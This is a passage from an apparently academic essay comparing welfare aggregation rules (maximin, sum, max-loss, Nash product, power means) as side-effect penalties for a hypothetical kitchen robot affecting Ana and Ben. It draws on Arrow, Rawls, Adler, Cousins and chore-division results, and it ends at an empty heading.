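To apply maximin, the robot must be able to tell whether Ben at one level is worse off than Ana at another, but not by how much. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) explain in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that maximin and leximin rankings therefore stay the same under any transformation that keeps the figures in order, as long as we apply the same one to everybody.

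Under the sum rule, the robot must determine how much larger Ana's loss of 3 is than Ben's loss of 1, since several small losses can outweigh a large one. This requires a common unit, but each person's scale can have its own zero because a loss is a difference between two levels. The max-loss rule requires slightly less information, because the robot only has to determine which loss is larger.

The Nash product of levels doesn't need a common unit, but it needs a true zero for each person. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) describes one proposed by Kaneko and Nakamura, who introduced the Nash social welfare function in 1979. They measured each person's welfare from one of the worst states anybody could imagine for everyone, such as the death of every member of society. Value functions don't usually have such a zero. In Alamdari and colleagues' kitchen, a value of zero means the cook has no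 steps left to take, which is the best possible situation.

Earlier, moving the zero of Ben's scale changed maximin's choice between A and B, and taking logarithms changed the max-loss rule's choice. The table adds two more rules, the sum and the Nash product, and a third correction, which changes the unit of Ben's scale.

| Rule | Original figures | Add 10 to all Ben's figures | Multiply all Ben's figures by 4 | Take logarithms of everybody's figures |
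|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | A | B | B | A |
| Sum (levels or unclipped losses) | B | B | A | A |
| Max-loss | B | B | A | A |
| Nash product of levels | A | B | A | A |

Maximin's ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only under the last correction, and the rankings of the sum and the max-loss rule only under the shift in Ben's zero. The Nash product's ranking never changes with Ben's unit. Taking logarithms happens to leave it unchanged here, but can change it in other cases. For example, the Nash product prefers (10, 2) to (4, 4), but prefers (4, 4) once we take logarithms.

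If the robot knows neither a common unit nor where anybody's zero is, no reasonable rule is left. Blackorby and Bossert report that no anonymous rule can then satisfy even the principle that an outcome is better if everybody is better off. The 1977 theorem helps to explain why. Allowing separate zeros already forces us to use the sum, which picks B. If we also allow separate units, we can multiply Ben's figures by 4, and the sum then picks A, so the same information would have to support both answers.

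Engineers face the same problem. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) considers how to divide cuts in electricity generation among producers, including households. It finds that full comparability of both levels and differences is hard to justify for households without detailed calibration of what energy is worth to each customer. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) ranks traffic outcomes by travellers' costs, adjusted for a reference. If the costs share a unit, such as money, the designer can compare the adjusted costs even when the underlying costs have different zero points. Without a shared unit, the method leads to the Nash product.

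D’Aspremont and Gevers were not convinced that needing less information is a reason to prefer leximin to the sum. They thought that once we allow comparisons between people at all, making only one kind doesn't really reduce the information we need, and that it is natural to assume we can compare both levels and differences. This seems less true of an AI agent, which may be able to compare the extra steps it causes people without being able to compare their levels.

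### When two people swap places

Suppose the robot can move Ana and Ben from (10, 3) to (3, 10). The total level is still 13, the lowest still 3, and the product still 30. Every anonymous rule on levels treats the two outcomes as equally good, because they contain the same numbers.

Ana, however, has lost 7 points. The total clipped loss is 7, and so is the largest individual loss. (The total unclipped loss is zero, as it has to be, because Ben's gain of 7 cancels Ana's loss.)

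The swap therefore adds nothing to a penalty based on levels, so the robot will make the swap for any extra task reward, even a hundredth of a point. With a clipped-loss penalty, the robot will make the swap only if the extra task reward exceeds 7β.

Anonymity is easier to defend in the setting d'Aspremont and Gevers had in mind, where a planner or ethical observer judges whole states of society. They argue that if one person's interests counted for more there, only that person's name would explain the privilege. But Ana's claim against the robot doesn't depend on her name. If Ben had started at 10 and Ana at 3, and the robot had swapped their levels, the clipped loss would also have been 7, and Ben would have had the complaint. The clipped-loss rule treats the two of them alike, but its result depends on what each had before the robot arrived.

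## Why can a rule that protects the worst-off choose to harm the better-off?

In Ana and Ben's kitchen, maximin on levels ranks option C above everything else the robot can do, including doing nothing. Option C takes 6 points of welfare from Ana and gives Ben 1. The robot picks it because it raises the lowest level from 3 to 4, and maximin scores an option only by its lowest level. Other rules that favour the worst-off give Ana's level some weight, but several of them would still take a lot from her to help Ben a little.

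### Only the lowest level counts

| Option | Levels (Ana, Ben) | Lowest level | Next-lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D (do nothing) | 10, 3 | 3 | 10 |
| A | 7, 3 | 3 | 7 |
| B | 10, 2 | 2 | 10 |
| E | 9, 2 | 2 | 9 |

Maximin uses only the third column. It ranks A and D equally, although Ana loses 3 points under A and Ben gains nothing, so the robot would choose A over D if A earned even slightly more task reward. Leximin uses the last column to break this tie in favour of D. C still ranks first without the tie-break, because its lowest level is higher than any other option's.

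Making Ana worse off does not in itself improve the maximin score. Option A narrows the gap between her and Ben but leaves the score unchanged. (A rule that rewarded equality for its own sake would count the narrower gap as an improvement, which is the basis of the "levelling-down objection" to such rules.) Under option C, the robot harms Ana only because doing so makes Ben better off.

In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), the economist Kenneth Arrow noted that under Rawls's maximin principle, any benefit to the worst-off person, however small, outweighs any loss to someone better off who stays above them. His example was a medical procedure that keeps people barely alive, with little satisfaction, and costs so much that everybody else ends up in poverty. Maximin seems to require the procedure. Harsanyi also argued, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve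 as a Basis for Morality?*, that the principle leads to absurd decisions.

Rawls's answer was that such cases won't come up in practice, because the prospects of the better-off and the worst-off tend to rise together. Arrow thought this was plainly false, since a government can cut taxes for the rich and welfare payments for the poor at the same time. He added that if everyone's welfare did rise together, maximin and the sum rule would lead to the same policies. Rawls also meant his principles for choosing social institutions, not for separate decisions about who gets what. A kitchen robot makes separate decisions of this kind, and nothing in the kitchen ties Ben's welfare to Ana's, so Rawls's answer doesn't help the designer much.

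The harm isn't always so lopsided. In the corridor example, the worst-case formula's choice made one person three steps worse off and the other two each three steps better off. That is a good result by most standards, but the formula would have selected the same action even if the person in the middle had gained nothing.

Maximin can also stop protecting Ben. Suppose a third person, Cal, will be at level 1 whatever the robot does. The lowest level is then 1 under all five options, so maximin ranks them equally. Leximin still protects Ben, because it then compares the next-lowest levels. But if the robot could raise Cal from 1 to 1.1 by taking 8 points from Ana and 1 from Ben, both rules would require it to do so. As Arrow noted, the worst-off person may be somebody who can't get much pleasure from anything, and that person would still determine the whole policy.

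The worst-case formula of Alamdari and colleagues, which they suggest may help avoid rare disasters, has a similar problem. One mistaken guess with a very low value can hide the effects on everybody else, as Cal does.

### How much will each rule take from Ana?

We can measure how much each rule lets Ana lose to save Ben one point. Suppose the robot can either let Ben fall from 3 to 2 and leave Ana at 10 (option B), or keep Ben at 3 and take x points from Ana (option A when x is 3). The measure is the largest x that the rule allows.

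Under the sum rule, the robot spares Ben if (10 − x) + 3 is at least 10 + 2, that is, if x is at most 1.

Under the Nash product rule, it spares him if (10 − x) × 3 is at least 10 × 2. Ana must keep at least 20/3, or about 6.67, so x can be at most about 3.33.

A rule between the Nash product and maximin is to maximise the sum of −1/v across people. This is the power mean with p = −1, and it gives a lot of weight to changes near zero. The robot spares Ben if

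−1/(10 − x) − 1/3 ≥ −1/10 − 1/2 = −0.6

This requires 1/(10 − x) to be at most 0.267. Ana must therefore keep at least 3.75, and x can be at most 6.25.

The lowest level in option B is 2, so under maximin the robot spares Ben if the levels in the other option, 10 − x and 3, are both above 2. This is true for any x below 8, and leximin gives the same result. When x is exactly 8, the two options tie under maximin, but under leximin the robot spares Ana.

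The last column of the table shows how many people the robot could harm to spare Ben if there were many people at level 10 and each would lose 1 point.

| Rule | Largest loss to Ana | Ana's level after that loss | People at level 10 who could each lose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Nash product | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3 |
| Sum of −1/v | 6.25 | 3.75 | 15 |
| Maximin and leximin | Anything below 8 | Just above 2 | Any number |

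Maximin goes slightly further here than Arrow's description suggests. If Ana loses 7.5, she ends up at 2.5, below Ben. The rule allows this because 2.5 is still higher than the 2 Ben would otherwise have had.

These limits can also depend on how well off Ana was to begin with. The sum rule never takes more than 1 point from her. The Nash product rule takes up to a third of whatever she has, because Ben would otherwise lose a third of what he has. The −1/v rule has no upper limit on the number of points it can take. Ben's fall from 3 to 2 lowers the score by 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, while cutting Ana down to 6 lowers it by less than 1/6, however high she started. If she started at 1,000, the rule would take about 994 points from her to save Ben one point.

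A designer can move closer to maximin by choosing a larger a in the family −v^(−a), where a = 1 gives the −1/v rule. Arrow used this family and showed that it approaches maximin as a grows. The most Ana can lose is 7.4 when a is 2 and 7.94 when a is 5. The rule also prefers C to doing nothing once a exceeds about 2.2, so maximin and leximin are not the only rules that would choose C.

Heitzig and Potham's objective for preserving people's power can also choose to harm the better-off. If we again read the welfare figures as bits of power and set ξ to 1, the objective scores C at 3.00 and doing nothing at 2.99. So the robot would choose C, cutting Ana's attainable goals from 1,024 to 16 in order to raise Ben's from 8 to 16.

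Generalised Gini weights, which Alamdari and colleagues suggested, make the limit on Ana's loss easier to control. With a weight of w on the lower level and 1 on the other, she can lose at most w, for any w from 1 to 7.

### Why a point might matter more to Ben

The usual defence of these rules is that a point of welfare matters more when it goes to somebody who is badly off. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, describes people who want everyone to do as well as possible but are especially concerned about the worse-off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the priority view. On this view, the importance of saving Ben a point depends on how badly off he is, not on how he compares with Ana, so it would be just as important if she were not there.

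Economists have a more precise principle, named after Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, which they usually apply to income. Adler (2013), in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, defends a version for welfare. It is an improvement to move welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one if

- the worse-off person gains exactly as much as the other loses,
- the worse-off person doesn't end up above the other, and
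- nobody else's welfare changes.

Adler also requires that the two people have behaved equally prudently, so that neither is to blame for being worse off.

For example, moving one point from Ana to Ben changes their levels from (10, 3) to (9, 4). The sum rule ranks the two outcomes equally, because the total is still 13. The Nash product rises from 30 to 36, and the sum of −1/v rises from −0.43 to −0.36. Leximin always ranks the outcome of such a transfer higher. Maximin also ranks it higher here, but would rank the two outcomes equally if Cal were in the kitchen at level 1.

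Adler argues for the principle by comparing the two people's claims. Ana and Ben each have a claim to the outcome that is better for them. Ben's claim is stronger because he has as much at stake as Ana, he is worse off than she is in either outcome, and nothing favors her claim over his.

This argument doesn't support C. Ana loses 6 points and Ben gains only 1, so they no longer have the same amount at stake. Adler calls a transfer "leaky" when the worse-off person gains less than the better-off person loses. He thinks his principle might help justify some leaky transfers, but accepts that a better-off person with enough at stake could have the stronger claim.

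The principle therefore supports taking 1 point from Ana to save Ben 1. Taking more from her needs a separate judgement about how much leakage is acceptable. The priority view doesn't settle this either, because, as Temkin says, how much the better-off should lose depends on how much extra weight we give to the worse-off. Someone who holds it can reject C by giving Ben's point less weight than Ana's six together. Maximin gives no weight to anything Ana has above the lowest level, and it is hard to see why concern for Ben should require that.

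Another defence rests on what people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be. Someone with an equal chance of being Ana or Ben would get 4 for certain under C, or an even chance of 10 or 3 under D. They would have to be very cautious to choose C. According to Arrow, Rawls thought such caution reasonable because a person's whole life is at stake, and because people choosing the principles of justice shouldn't rely on probabilities. The first reason is much weaker when only one session in a kitchen is at stake.

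Arrow also questioned whether maximin avoids Rawls's objection that utilitarianism sacrifices some people for the benefit of others. Maximin requires the better-off to make sacrifices whenever that would help the worst-off, so it too seems to use some people as means.

### Losing resources and losing welfare

The figures in the table measure welfare, so they should already reflect a poor person's greater need for money. C may seem more acceptable if we think of the figures as money, because taking £6 from a rich person to give a poor person £1 is wasteful but might still do more good than harm.

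Suppose each person's welfare is the base-2 logarithm of the number of coins they have, so every doubling adds one point. Ana has 1,024 coins and Ben has 8, which gives their baselines of 10 and 3. Option B takes 4 coins from Ben. The table shows how many coins each rule would take from Ana to prevent that loss.

| Rule | Most coins Ana can lose to save Ben 4 |
|---|---|
| Sum of coins | 4 |
| Nash product of coins | 512 |
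| Sum of welfare | 512 |
| Nash product of welfare | About 922 |
| Sum of −1/v, with v as welfare | About 1,011 |
| Maximin, on coins or welfare | Just under 1,020 |

The sum of welfare gives no extra weight to the worst-off, but it still favours taking up to 128 of Ana's coins for each coin saved for Ben. Arrow pointed out that the sum rule also favours equal incomes if everybody has the same utility function and each extra pound adds less satisfaction than the one before, leaving aside the effect on incentives to work. Blackorby and colleagues note that a rule can be indifferent to how welfare is distributed but not to how income is distributed.

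The second and third rows are equal because multiplying the coins is the same as adding their logarithms. Applying the Nash product to coins already allows for diminishing returns, so applying it to welfare allows for them twice. Under option C, the robot would destroy 1,008 of Ana's coins and give Ben 8.

People who hold the priority view want this second allowance, but it is easy to make by mistake. Greene and Baron (2001), in *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, asked participants to judge different distributions of money or life expectancy. As expected, participants were less sensitive to changes at the high end of each scale. They also rated the utility of individual outcomes, and then judged distributions described by those ratings. They discounted the high end again by a similar amount, although the ratings already included the first discount.

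A designer who looks at a table of welfare figures and feels that Ben's point obviously matters more may be treating welfare as if it were money. That feeling is therefore weak evidence for the priority view, though this doesn't show that the view is wrong.

The designer also has to find out what the agent's figures measure. In the simulated kitchen, the value function counts steps, which, like money, don't directly measure welfare. An extra step is harder for a cook on crutches, but it still counts as one step. Arrow gives the example of a person with haemophilia who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year to be roughly as safe from bleeding as other people. If that person has the same income as everybody else, a robot that measures levels by income will rate them as equally well off, even though they are worse off.

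### What the max-loss rule ignores

The max-loss rule would never choose C over doing nothing, but it ignores how badly off people are to begin with.

Suppose Ana's baseline is 10 and Ben's is 1, and a level of 0 means destitution. The robot has to take either 1.1 points from Ana or 1 point from Ben. Under the max-loss rule, it takes the point from Ben because 1 is the smaller loss, and this leaves him destitute. Under maximin or the Nash product, it would take the 1.1 points from Ana. The sum rule would lead to the same action as max-loss, because Ana's and Ben's levels would then total 10 instead of 9.9.

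The max-loss rule would give the same answer if Ben's baseline were 1,000. It also fails the Pigou-Dalton principle. With baselines of 10 for Ana and 3 for Ben, it ranks (10, 2) and (9, 3) equally, because the largest loss is 1 in both cases. It ranks every transfer from Ana to Ben below leaving both at their baselines, though a designer may not want the robot to make such transfers anyway.

Like maximin, the max-loss rule ignores how many people are harmed. It would take 1 point each from Ben and a hundred other people rather than 1.1 points from Ana, whereas the sum rule would take the 1.1 points from Ana. In the original table, max-loss also ranks B and E equally, although E takes a point from Ana as well as one from Ben.

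Measuring losses in welfare rather than coins makes the rule less harsh towards poor people. If the robot measured losses in coins, it would take 4 coins from Ben, who has 8, rather than 5 from Ana, who has 1,024. If it measured them in welfare, it would take up to 512 coins from Ana before it took 4 from Ben. But it would still take from Ben if he stood to lose 1 point of welfare, which was all he had, and Ana stood to lose 1.1. On the priority view, Ana should lose the 1.1 points instead, and weighting Ben's loss by just over 1.1 would produce that result.

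## Why does the Nash product fail on losses?

An agent following the Nash product rule maximises a product, but a designer wants losses to be small, and no way of combining the two gives a usable penalty. A robot that minimises the product of losses can harm one person without limit, provided it spares another, while one that maximises the product has an incentive to harm people. The product works on levels, and on the fraction of baseline welfare each person keeps, because larger values of both are better.

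### Multiplying Ana's and Ben's losses

The table shows two ways of multiplying Ana's and Ben's figures. A gain here is a level minus a baseline, so it is negative when somebody loses.

| Option | Clipped losses (Ana, Ben) | Product of clipped losses | Gains (Ana, Ben) | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (do nothing) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| A | 3, 0 | 0 | −3, 0 | 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, −1 | 0 |
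| C | 6, 0 | 0 | −6, 1 | −6 |
| E | 1, 1 | 1 | −1, −1 | 1 |

Suppose the robot minimises the product of clipped losses. A, B and C then tie with doing nothing, because each spares one person, which makes the product zero. E ranks last. The robot would take 6 points from Ana rather than 1 point each from her and Ben. Increasing β doesn't help, because any multiple of zero is zero.

If Ana has lost x and Ben has lost y, the product is xy, so taking one more point from Ana adds y to the penalty. If Ben has lost nothing, harming Ana adds nothing. Adding bystanders makes this worse. If the robot's list includes a neighbour who is away for the week and loses nothing, the penalty is zero whatever happens to Ana and Ben.

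The rule also fails when no loss is zero. It ranks losses of 3 and 0.1, whose product is 0.3, as better than losses of 1 and 1, whose product is 1.

Maximising the product of gains is closer to what the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. His solution to a bargaining problem picks the agreement with the largest product of gains, each measured from what that person would get without a deal. Nash considered only agreements that leave nobody worse off. Without that restriction, two losses multiply to a positive number, so E scores 1 and beats doing nothing. Taking 5 points from Ana and 2 from Ben would score 10. If three people each lost 1 point, the score would be −1, so the sign of the score depends on whether the number of losers is odd or even.

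Nash's restriction leaves doing nothing as the only option in the table. That is sensible when the robot is free to do nothing, but it doesn't help a robot whose task forces it to choose between A and B.

The designer could also minimise the product of unclipped losses. With two people, this equals the product of gains, so C, at −6, ranks first. The robot would get credit for harming Ana because Ben gains.

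The remaining possibility is to maximise the product of clipped losses. E ranks first again, and any option that hurt both people more would rank higher still. *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions* (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026) rejects both maximising and minimising the product for the related problem of dividing chores, because maximising it gives the chores to the people who dislike them most and minimising it just leaves one person with no chores.

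### Logarithms and small constants

On levels, people often replace the Nash product with the equivalent sum of logarithms, which is easier to optimise. But a well-behaved robot normally causes a clipped loss of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. If we treat that logarithm as minus infinity, A, B, C and D tie again.

*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) deals with zeros by adding a small number ε to every figure and letting ε shrink towards zero. This makes the product well defined, but it is still zero whenever any figure is zero, so the ties remain.

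A programmer might keep ε at some fixed value instead. With two people the product becomes

(ε + x)(ε + y) = ε² + ε(x + y) + xy

The ε² is a constant. If we drop it and divide by ε, which doesn't affect the ranking, we get

x + y + xy/ε

This is the total loss plus xy/ε, an extra penalty that applies only when both people lose something. With ε at 0.1, the scores for D, B, A, C and E are 0, 1, 3, 6 and 12. There are no longer any ties, but the robot would still choose C over E. It would choose E over C only if ε were above 0.25, and E over A only if ε were above 1. As ε grows, the extra penalty shrinks toward zero and the rule approaches the sum rule. At every value of ε, however, the rule penalizes taking 1 point from each of two people more than taking 2 points from one person. A designer who chose the product to share burdens more evenly would get a rule that favors concentrating them.

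### The geometry

Suppose the robot does the same job every day, choosing A on a fraction q of days and B on the rest. Ana's average loss is then 3q and Ben's is 1 − q.

| Share of days on A | Average losses (Ana, Ben) | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| ¼ | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.56 |
| ½ | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.75 |
| ¾ | 2.25, 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 3, 0 | 0 |

The product is zero at both ends and largest in the middle, so a robot that minimises it will pick either A every day or B every day, with no reason to prefer one to the other.

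The same thing happens with any convex set of possible losses, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. This is because, as Cookson and colleagues state, the lists of figures whose product is at least λ form a convex set for any positive number λ. That follows from the logarithm being concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards. A mixture of two outcomes therefore has a product at least as large as the smaller of their two products, so some extreme point, an outcome that isn't itself a mixture of others, always has the smallest product.

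On a graph with Ana's figure on one axis and Ben's on the other, the points with a given product lie on a curve that bows towards the origin. With benefits, we want the furthest curve we can reach, which typically touches the set of possible outcomes in the middle, where both people get a share. With losses, we want the nearest curve, which takes us to a corner of the set, often on an axis, where one person's loss is zero.

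If the robot instead minimises the sum of the squared average losses, 9q² + (1 − q)², the best q is 0.1, so Ana loses 0.3 on average and Ben loses 0.9. The curves along which this sum is constant are arcs of circles around the origin. They bow outwards, so the smallest arc that reaches the set can touch it away from its corners.

### Exponents for benefits and exponents for harms

The power mean puts these cases on one scale, with an exponent of p = 0 giving the Nash product. The table applies it to losses of (3, 0) and (1, 1), and a smaller result is better. The last column gives the loss to one person, 2^(1/p), that counts the same under the rule as a loss of 1 for each person.

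| Exponent p | Power mean of (3, 0) | Power mean of (1, 1) | Preferred | Loss to one person that equals 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.12 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| ½ | 0.75 | 1 | (3, 0) | 4 |
| Approaching 0 | Approaches 0 | 1 | (3, 0) | No limit |

For this pair, the preference switches at p ≈ 0.63. The switch comes below 1 because (3, 0) also has the larger total. For (2, 0) and (1, 1), which have the same total, it comes at exactly 1.

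With an exponent below 1, each further point of harm to the same person adds less to the sum. At p = ½, the first point Ana loses adds 1, the second adds 0.41 and the third adds 0.32. Once the robot has started harming her, continuing adds less than starting on Ben. At p = 2, the three points add 1, 3 and 5, so spreading the harm gives a lower sum. We want the diminishing pattern for benefits, because a point of welfare should count for most when it goes to somebody who has little.

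Cousins turned this into a general result. Cousins uses "welfare" for a combined measure of something good, such as utility, and coined "malfare" for a combined measure of something bad, such as loss. Five standard conditions apply to both:

- Raising somebody's figure raises the combined measure.
- The measure is anonymous.
- Small changes in the figures don't cause jumps in the ranking.
- People whose figures are the same under two options don't affect how those options compare.
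- Multiplying everyone's figures by the same number doesn't change the ranking.

A theorem of Gérard Debreu and W. M. Gorman implies that any measure that meets these conditions ranks outcomes as some power mean does. Cousins then adds a form of the Pigou-Dalton principle, under which evening out the figures must not lower combined welfare or raise combined malfare. This requires an exponent of at most 1 for welfare and at least 1 for malfare. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) restates these ranges.

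The sum rule (p = 1) is the only one allowed for both welfare and malfare. The max-loss rule is the limit of malfare as p goes to infinity. The Nash product corresponds to p = 0, below the range for harms, which starts at p = 1. Negative exponents are even further outside that range. At minus infinity, the robot would minimise the smallest loss, and so prioritise the bystander who loses least.

Cousins's first condition applies strictly only when nobody's figure is zero. A designer can often assume this for welfare levels, but clipped losses will be zero for most bystanders most of the time. A single zero makes the whole product zero, regardless of what happens to anyone else.

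The product is also sensitive to errors close to zero. Suppose Ana loses 3 and the robot estimates Ben's loss as 0.01 when it is really zero. The geometric mean of the two losses, which is the power mean with p = 0, jumps from 0 to 0.17. Cousins proved that when p is at least 1, the power mean can't move by more than the largest error in any one person's figure, so here it would move by at most 0.01.

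Rare harms cause the same difficulty. If Ana loses 1 for certain and Ben has a one in 10,000 chance of losing 1, the geometric mean of their expected losses is 0.01, a hundred times Ben's expected loss. The robot would see Ben harmed about once in 10,000 episodes on average, and until it did, it would probably estimate the geometric mean as zero. Cousins used a similar example, with utilities in place of losses, to show that the Nash product takes far more data to estimate than an ordinary average.

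Cousins also tested the permitted exponents for harms, from 1 to 32, on a classifier that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. With an exponent of 1, the classifier did badly on the smaller racial groups. As the exponent rose, the measured error generally increased for white and Asian people and fell for the others. Black people, 9.64% of the data, saw most of the early improvement, and Native Americans, 0.96% of the data, benefited sharply at higher exponents. The classifier also overfitted more as the exponent rose, because its training depended increasingly on a few hundred people. Higher exponents therefore shift harm away from the people who bear most of it, but make the classifier somewhat less reliable.

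### Turning losses back into benefits

A designer who wants to keep the Nash product could choose a ceiling K, higher than any possible loss, subtract each person's loss from K, and multiply the results. If Ana loses x and Ben loses y, the robot would maximise (K − x)(K − y). This does favour sharing. With any K above 6, the robot would choose E over A, and A over C.

But how strongly the Nash product favours sharing depends on K. Suppose the robot can take either 3 points from Ana alone or 1.6 points from each of the two people. With K at 10, the scores are 70 and 70.56, so the robot spreads the loss. With K at 20, the same losses give scores of 340 and 338.56, so the robot takes the 3 points from Ana.

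Cousins objects to this method for that reason, and because some losses have no upper limit, so no ceiling K is high enough. As K increases, the rule approaches the sum. Among the power means, only the sum and the two extremes rank outcomes the same way after losses are converted to benefits. For example, minimising the largest loss is the same as maximising the smallest K − x, whatever K is.

### Nash's conditions, restated for losses

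Nash started from a few conditions that a reasonable solution should meet, and proved that only the product meets them. We can ask what the same conditions imply for losses.

Mariotti and Villar (2005), in *The Nash rationing problem*, found that no rule that always returns a single answer can satisfy the obvious restatement of them. A small example shows the conflict. It uses three conditions, in roughly the form that Cookson and colleagues give them, and allows the robot to choose by lottery:

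- **Symmetry:** if either Ana alone or Ben alone must lose 1 point, the robot tosses a fair coin.
- **Scale:** the choice doesn't depend on the units in which the robot measures each person's losses.
- **Contraction:** if the robot's choice is still available in a smaller problem, it makes the same choice there. A problem counts as smaller if the original one had something at least as good for everybody as each of its outcomes.

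The first two conditions together mean that if the robot must choose between Ana alone losing a and Ben alone losing b, it tosses a coin, whatever a and b are. Their expected losses are then a/2 and b/2.

Now suppose the robot has two options. Under G, Ana loses 1 and Ben loses 2, and under H, Ana loses 2 and Ben loses 1. In another problem, either Ana alone loses 2 or Ben alone loses 4. The coin toss there gives the same expected losses as G, (1, 2), and the lotteries available can match or beat any mixture of G and H. By contraction, the robot must choose G. But if the other problem is one in which either Ana alone loses 4 or Ben alone loses 2, the same argument requires the robot to choose H. If instead either Ana alone or Ben alone loses 3, the robot must toss a coin between G and H.

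This conflict doesn't arise with benefits, because the product has only one maximum on a convex set of benefits. Here, three points are equally good candidates.

Mariotti and Villar therefore allow a rule to return a set of answers. They show that one extension of Nash's conditions still can't be met, but another leads to what they call the Nash rationing solution. This solution contains the outcomes that maximise a weighted sum of utilities, with weights chosen so that everybody's weighted loss is the same. In the example, G qualifies if Ana's losses have twice the weight of Ben's. The weighted losses are then 2 and 2, for a total of 4, while H would have a total of 5. H qualifies with the weights reversed, and the coin toss with equal weights.

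Without the option of doing nothing in Ana and Ben's kitchen, the solution is a coin toss between A and B. With a weight of 1 for Ana and 3 for Ben, each has a weighted expected loss of 1.5. The product of their expected losses is 0.75, the *largest* value it reaches on the line between A and B. The expected total loss is 2, but the robot could have chosen B, for a loss of only 1.

A coin toss is defensible under Mariotti and Villar's assumption that nobody can compare one person's units with another's, because the robot then doesn't know whether Ana's 3 points are worth more than Ben's 1. If the robot does know, there is little reason to accept a rule that discards the information.

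### Dividing chores

Economists have worked out the consequences in most detail for chores. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) studies how to divide items that people may like or dislike, such as teaching loads or the assets and debts of a partnership. In the method it uses, competitive division, every chore has a price. Everyone must take on chores with the same total price, and each person chooses the set they find least unpleasant.

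With goods, under fairly broad assumptions about preferences, the competitive division maximises the product of utilities, and everybody's utility is uniquely determined. With chores, Bogomolnaia and colleagues proved that the competitive divisions are the critical points of the product of disutilities on the efficient frontier, the set of outcomes that nobody can improve for one person without making another worse off. At a critical point, the tangent to the product's curve also touches the set of possible outcomes without cutting through it. The point can be a local maximum or a local minimum. They note that minimising the product leads to a boundary point where the product is zero, which isn't a competitive division.

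In one of their examples, two people share three chores, a, b and c. The first person's disutilities for the chores are 1, 3 and 1, and the second person's are 2, 1 and 1. There are four competitive divisions.

| First person does | Second person does | Costs | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b and c | 1, 2 | 2 |
| a and half of c | b and half of c | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.25 |
| a and c | b | 2, 1 | 2 |
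| a, c and a sixth of b | The rest of b | 2.5, 0.83 | 2.08 |

As we move along the frontier from the second person doing everything to the first person doing everything, the product rises from 0 to 2.25, falls to 2, rises to 2.08 and falls back to 0. The first person's loss more than doubles between the first of these three turning points and the last, and the theory doesn't determine which division to choose. Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest the one with the largest product, which here is the even split, but offer no specific ethical argument for it.

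The number of competitive divisions can grow exponentially with the number of people and chores. One example with six people and five chores has 31 of them.

Other rules for chores also have problems. Bogomolnaia and colleagues proved that with at least four people and two chores, no rule that returns a single division can be efficient, envy-free and continuous. An efficient, envy-free rule must therefore sometimes switch to a very different division after a tiny change in somebody's figures. If an AI agent estimates those figures, a small error could change the division greatly.

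They also proved that reducing the amount of work can leave someone worse off. Suppose one chore costs Ana 1 and Ben 4, and another costs Ana 4 and Ben 1. Under an efficient division, at least one of them has a cost of no more than 1. Suppose that person is Ana, and the chore she finds easy then shrinks to a ninth of its size. If Ben is guaranteed a cost no higher than that of doing half of each chore, his cost can't exceed about 0.72. Ana then has to do at least 0.28 of the chore she dislikes, which raises her cost from at most 1 to at least 1.11. With goods and additive utilities, the competitive rule never leaves anyone worse off when there is more to divide.

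### One decision that harms several people

Chores are still an easier problem than side effects, because one person can do a chore in place of another, whereas a robot that contaminates a kitchen affects everyone who uses it. Cookson and colleagues study this kind of case, which they call public bads. For instance, a community has to choose where to put a landfill or a highway, possibly by lottery, and each site harms different residents to different degrees. Cookson and colleagues assume that every option harms somebody, which excludes doing nothing.

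One natural way to rescue minimisation is to choose the option under which the most people lose nothing, and break ties by minimising the product of the remaining losses. Without option D, the robot would pick B, because A, B and C each spare one person and the remaining losses are 3, 1 and 6. Cookson and colleagues prove that this procedure always gives a "proportionally fair" result, meaning that if we divide each person's loss under any alternative by their loss under the chosen option, the ratios average at least 1.

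However, they don't think this is enough to make a result fair. If Ben loses nothing under an option, any alternative that gives him a loss, however small, has an infinite ratio for him, so it can't overturn the choice. Proportional fairness therefore accepts both A and B. The procedure would also take 100 points from Ana rather than 1 from each of them.

Cookson and colleagues then consider proportionally fair lotteries under which everybody has some expected loss. These correspond to Mariotti and Villar's solution. They always exist if, for each person, there is an option that harms only that person, as A and B do for Ana and Ben. Otherwise there may be none. If one option gives two people losses of 1 and 2, and the other gives them losses of 0 and 3, the only proportionally fair choice is the second option, under which the first person loses nothing.

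Even when such a lottery exists, it can treat large groups badly. Suppose one option takes 1 point from each of 100 people, and another takes 1 point from a single person. If the robot picks the first option with probability q, the product of expected losses is q¹⁰⁰(1 − q), which is largest when q is 100/101. The lottery therefore almost always harms the 100 people. Adding people to the group makes harm to it even more likely, because each person adds another factor of q to the product being maximized.

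This failure follows partly from Nash's conditions. Cookson and colleagues define a weak guarantee called individual fair share. With two people, it means that neither person's expected loss is more than halfway from their best available outcome to their worst. They prove that no rule that meets the symmetry and contraction conditions can always provide this guarantee.

Start with a two-person problem in which either Ana alone or Ben alone must lose 1. Symmetry requires a coin toss, with expected losses of ½ each. Now suppose the options are that Ana alone loses 1 or that both lose ½. Losses of ½ each are still available, so contraction requires the robot to take ½ from each of them. But ½ is now the most Ben can lose, so his fair share is a loss of at most ¼.

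### Flipped-MNW in the kitchen

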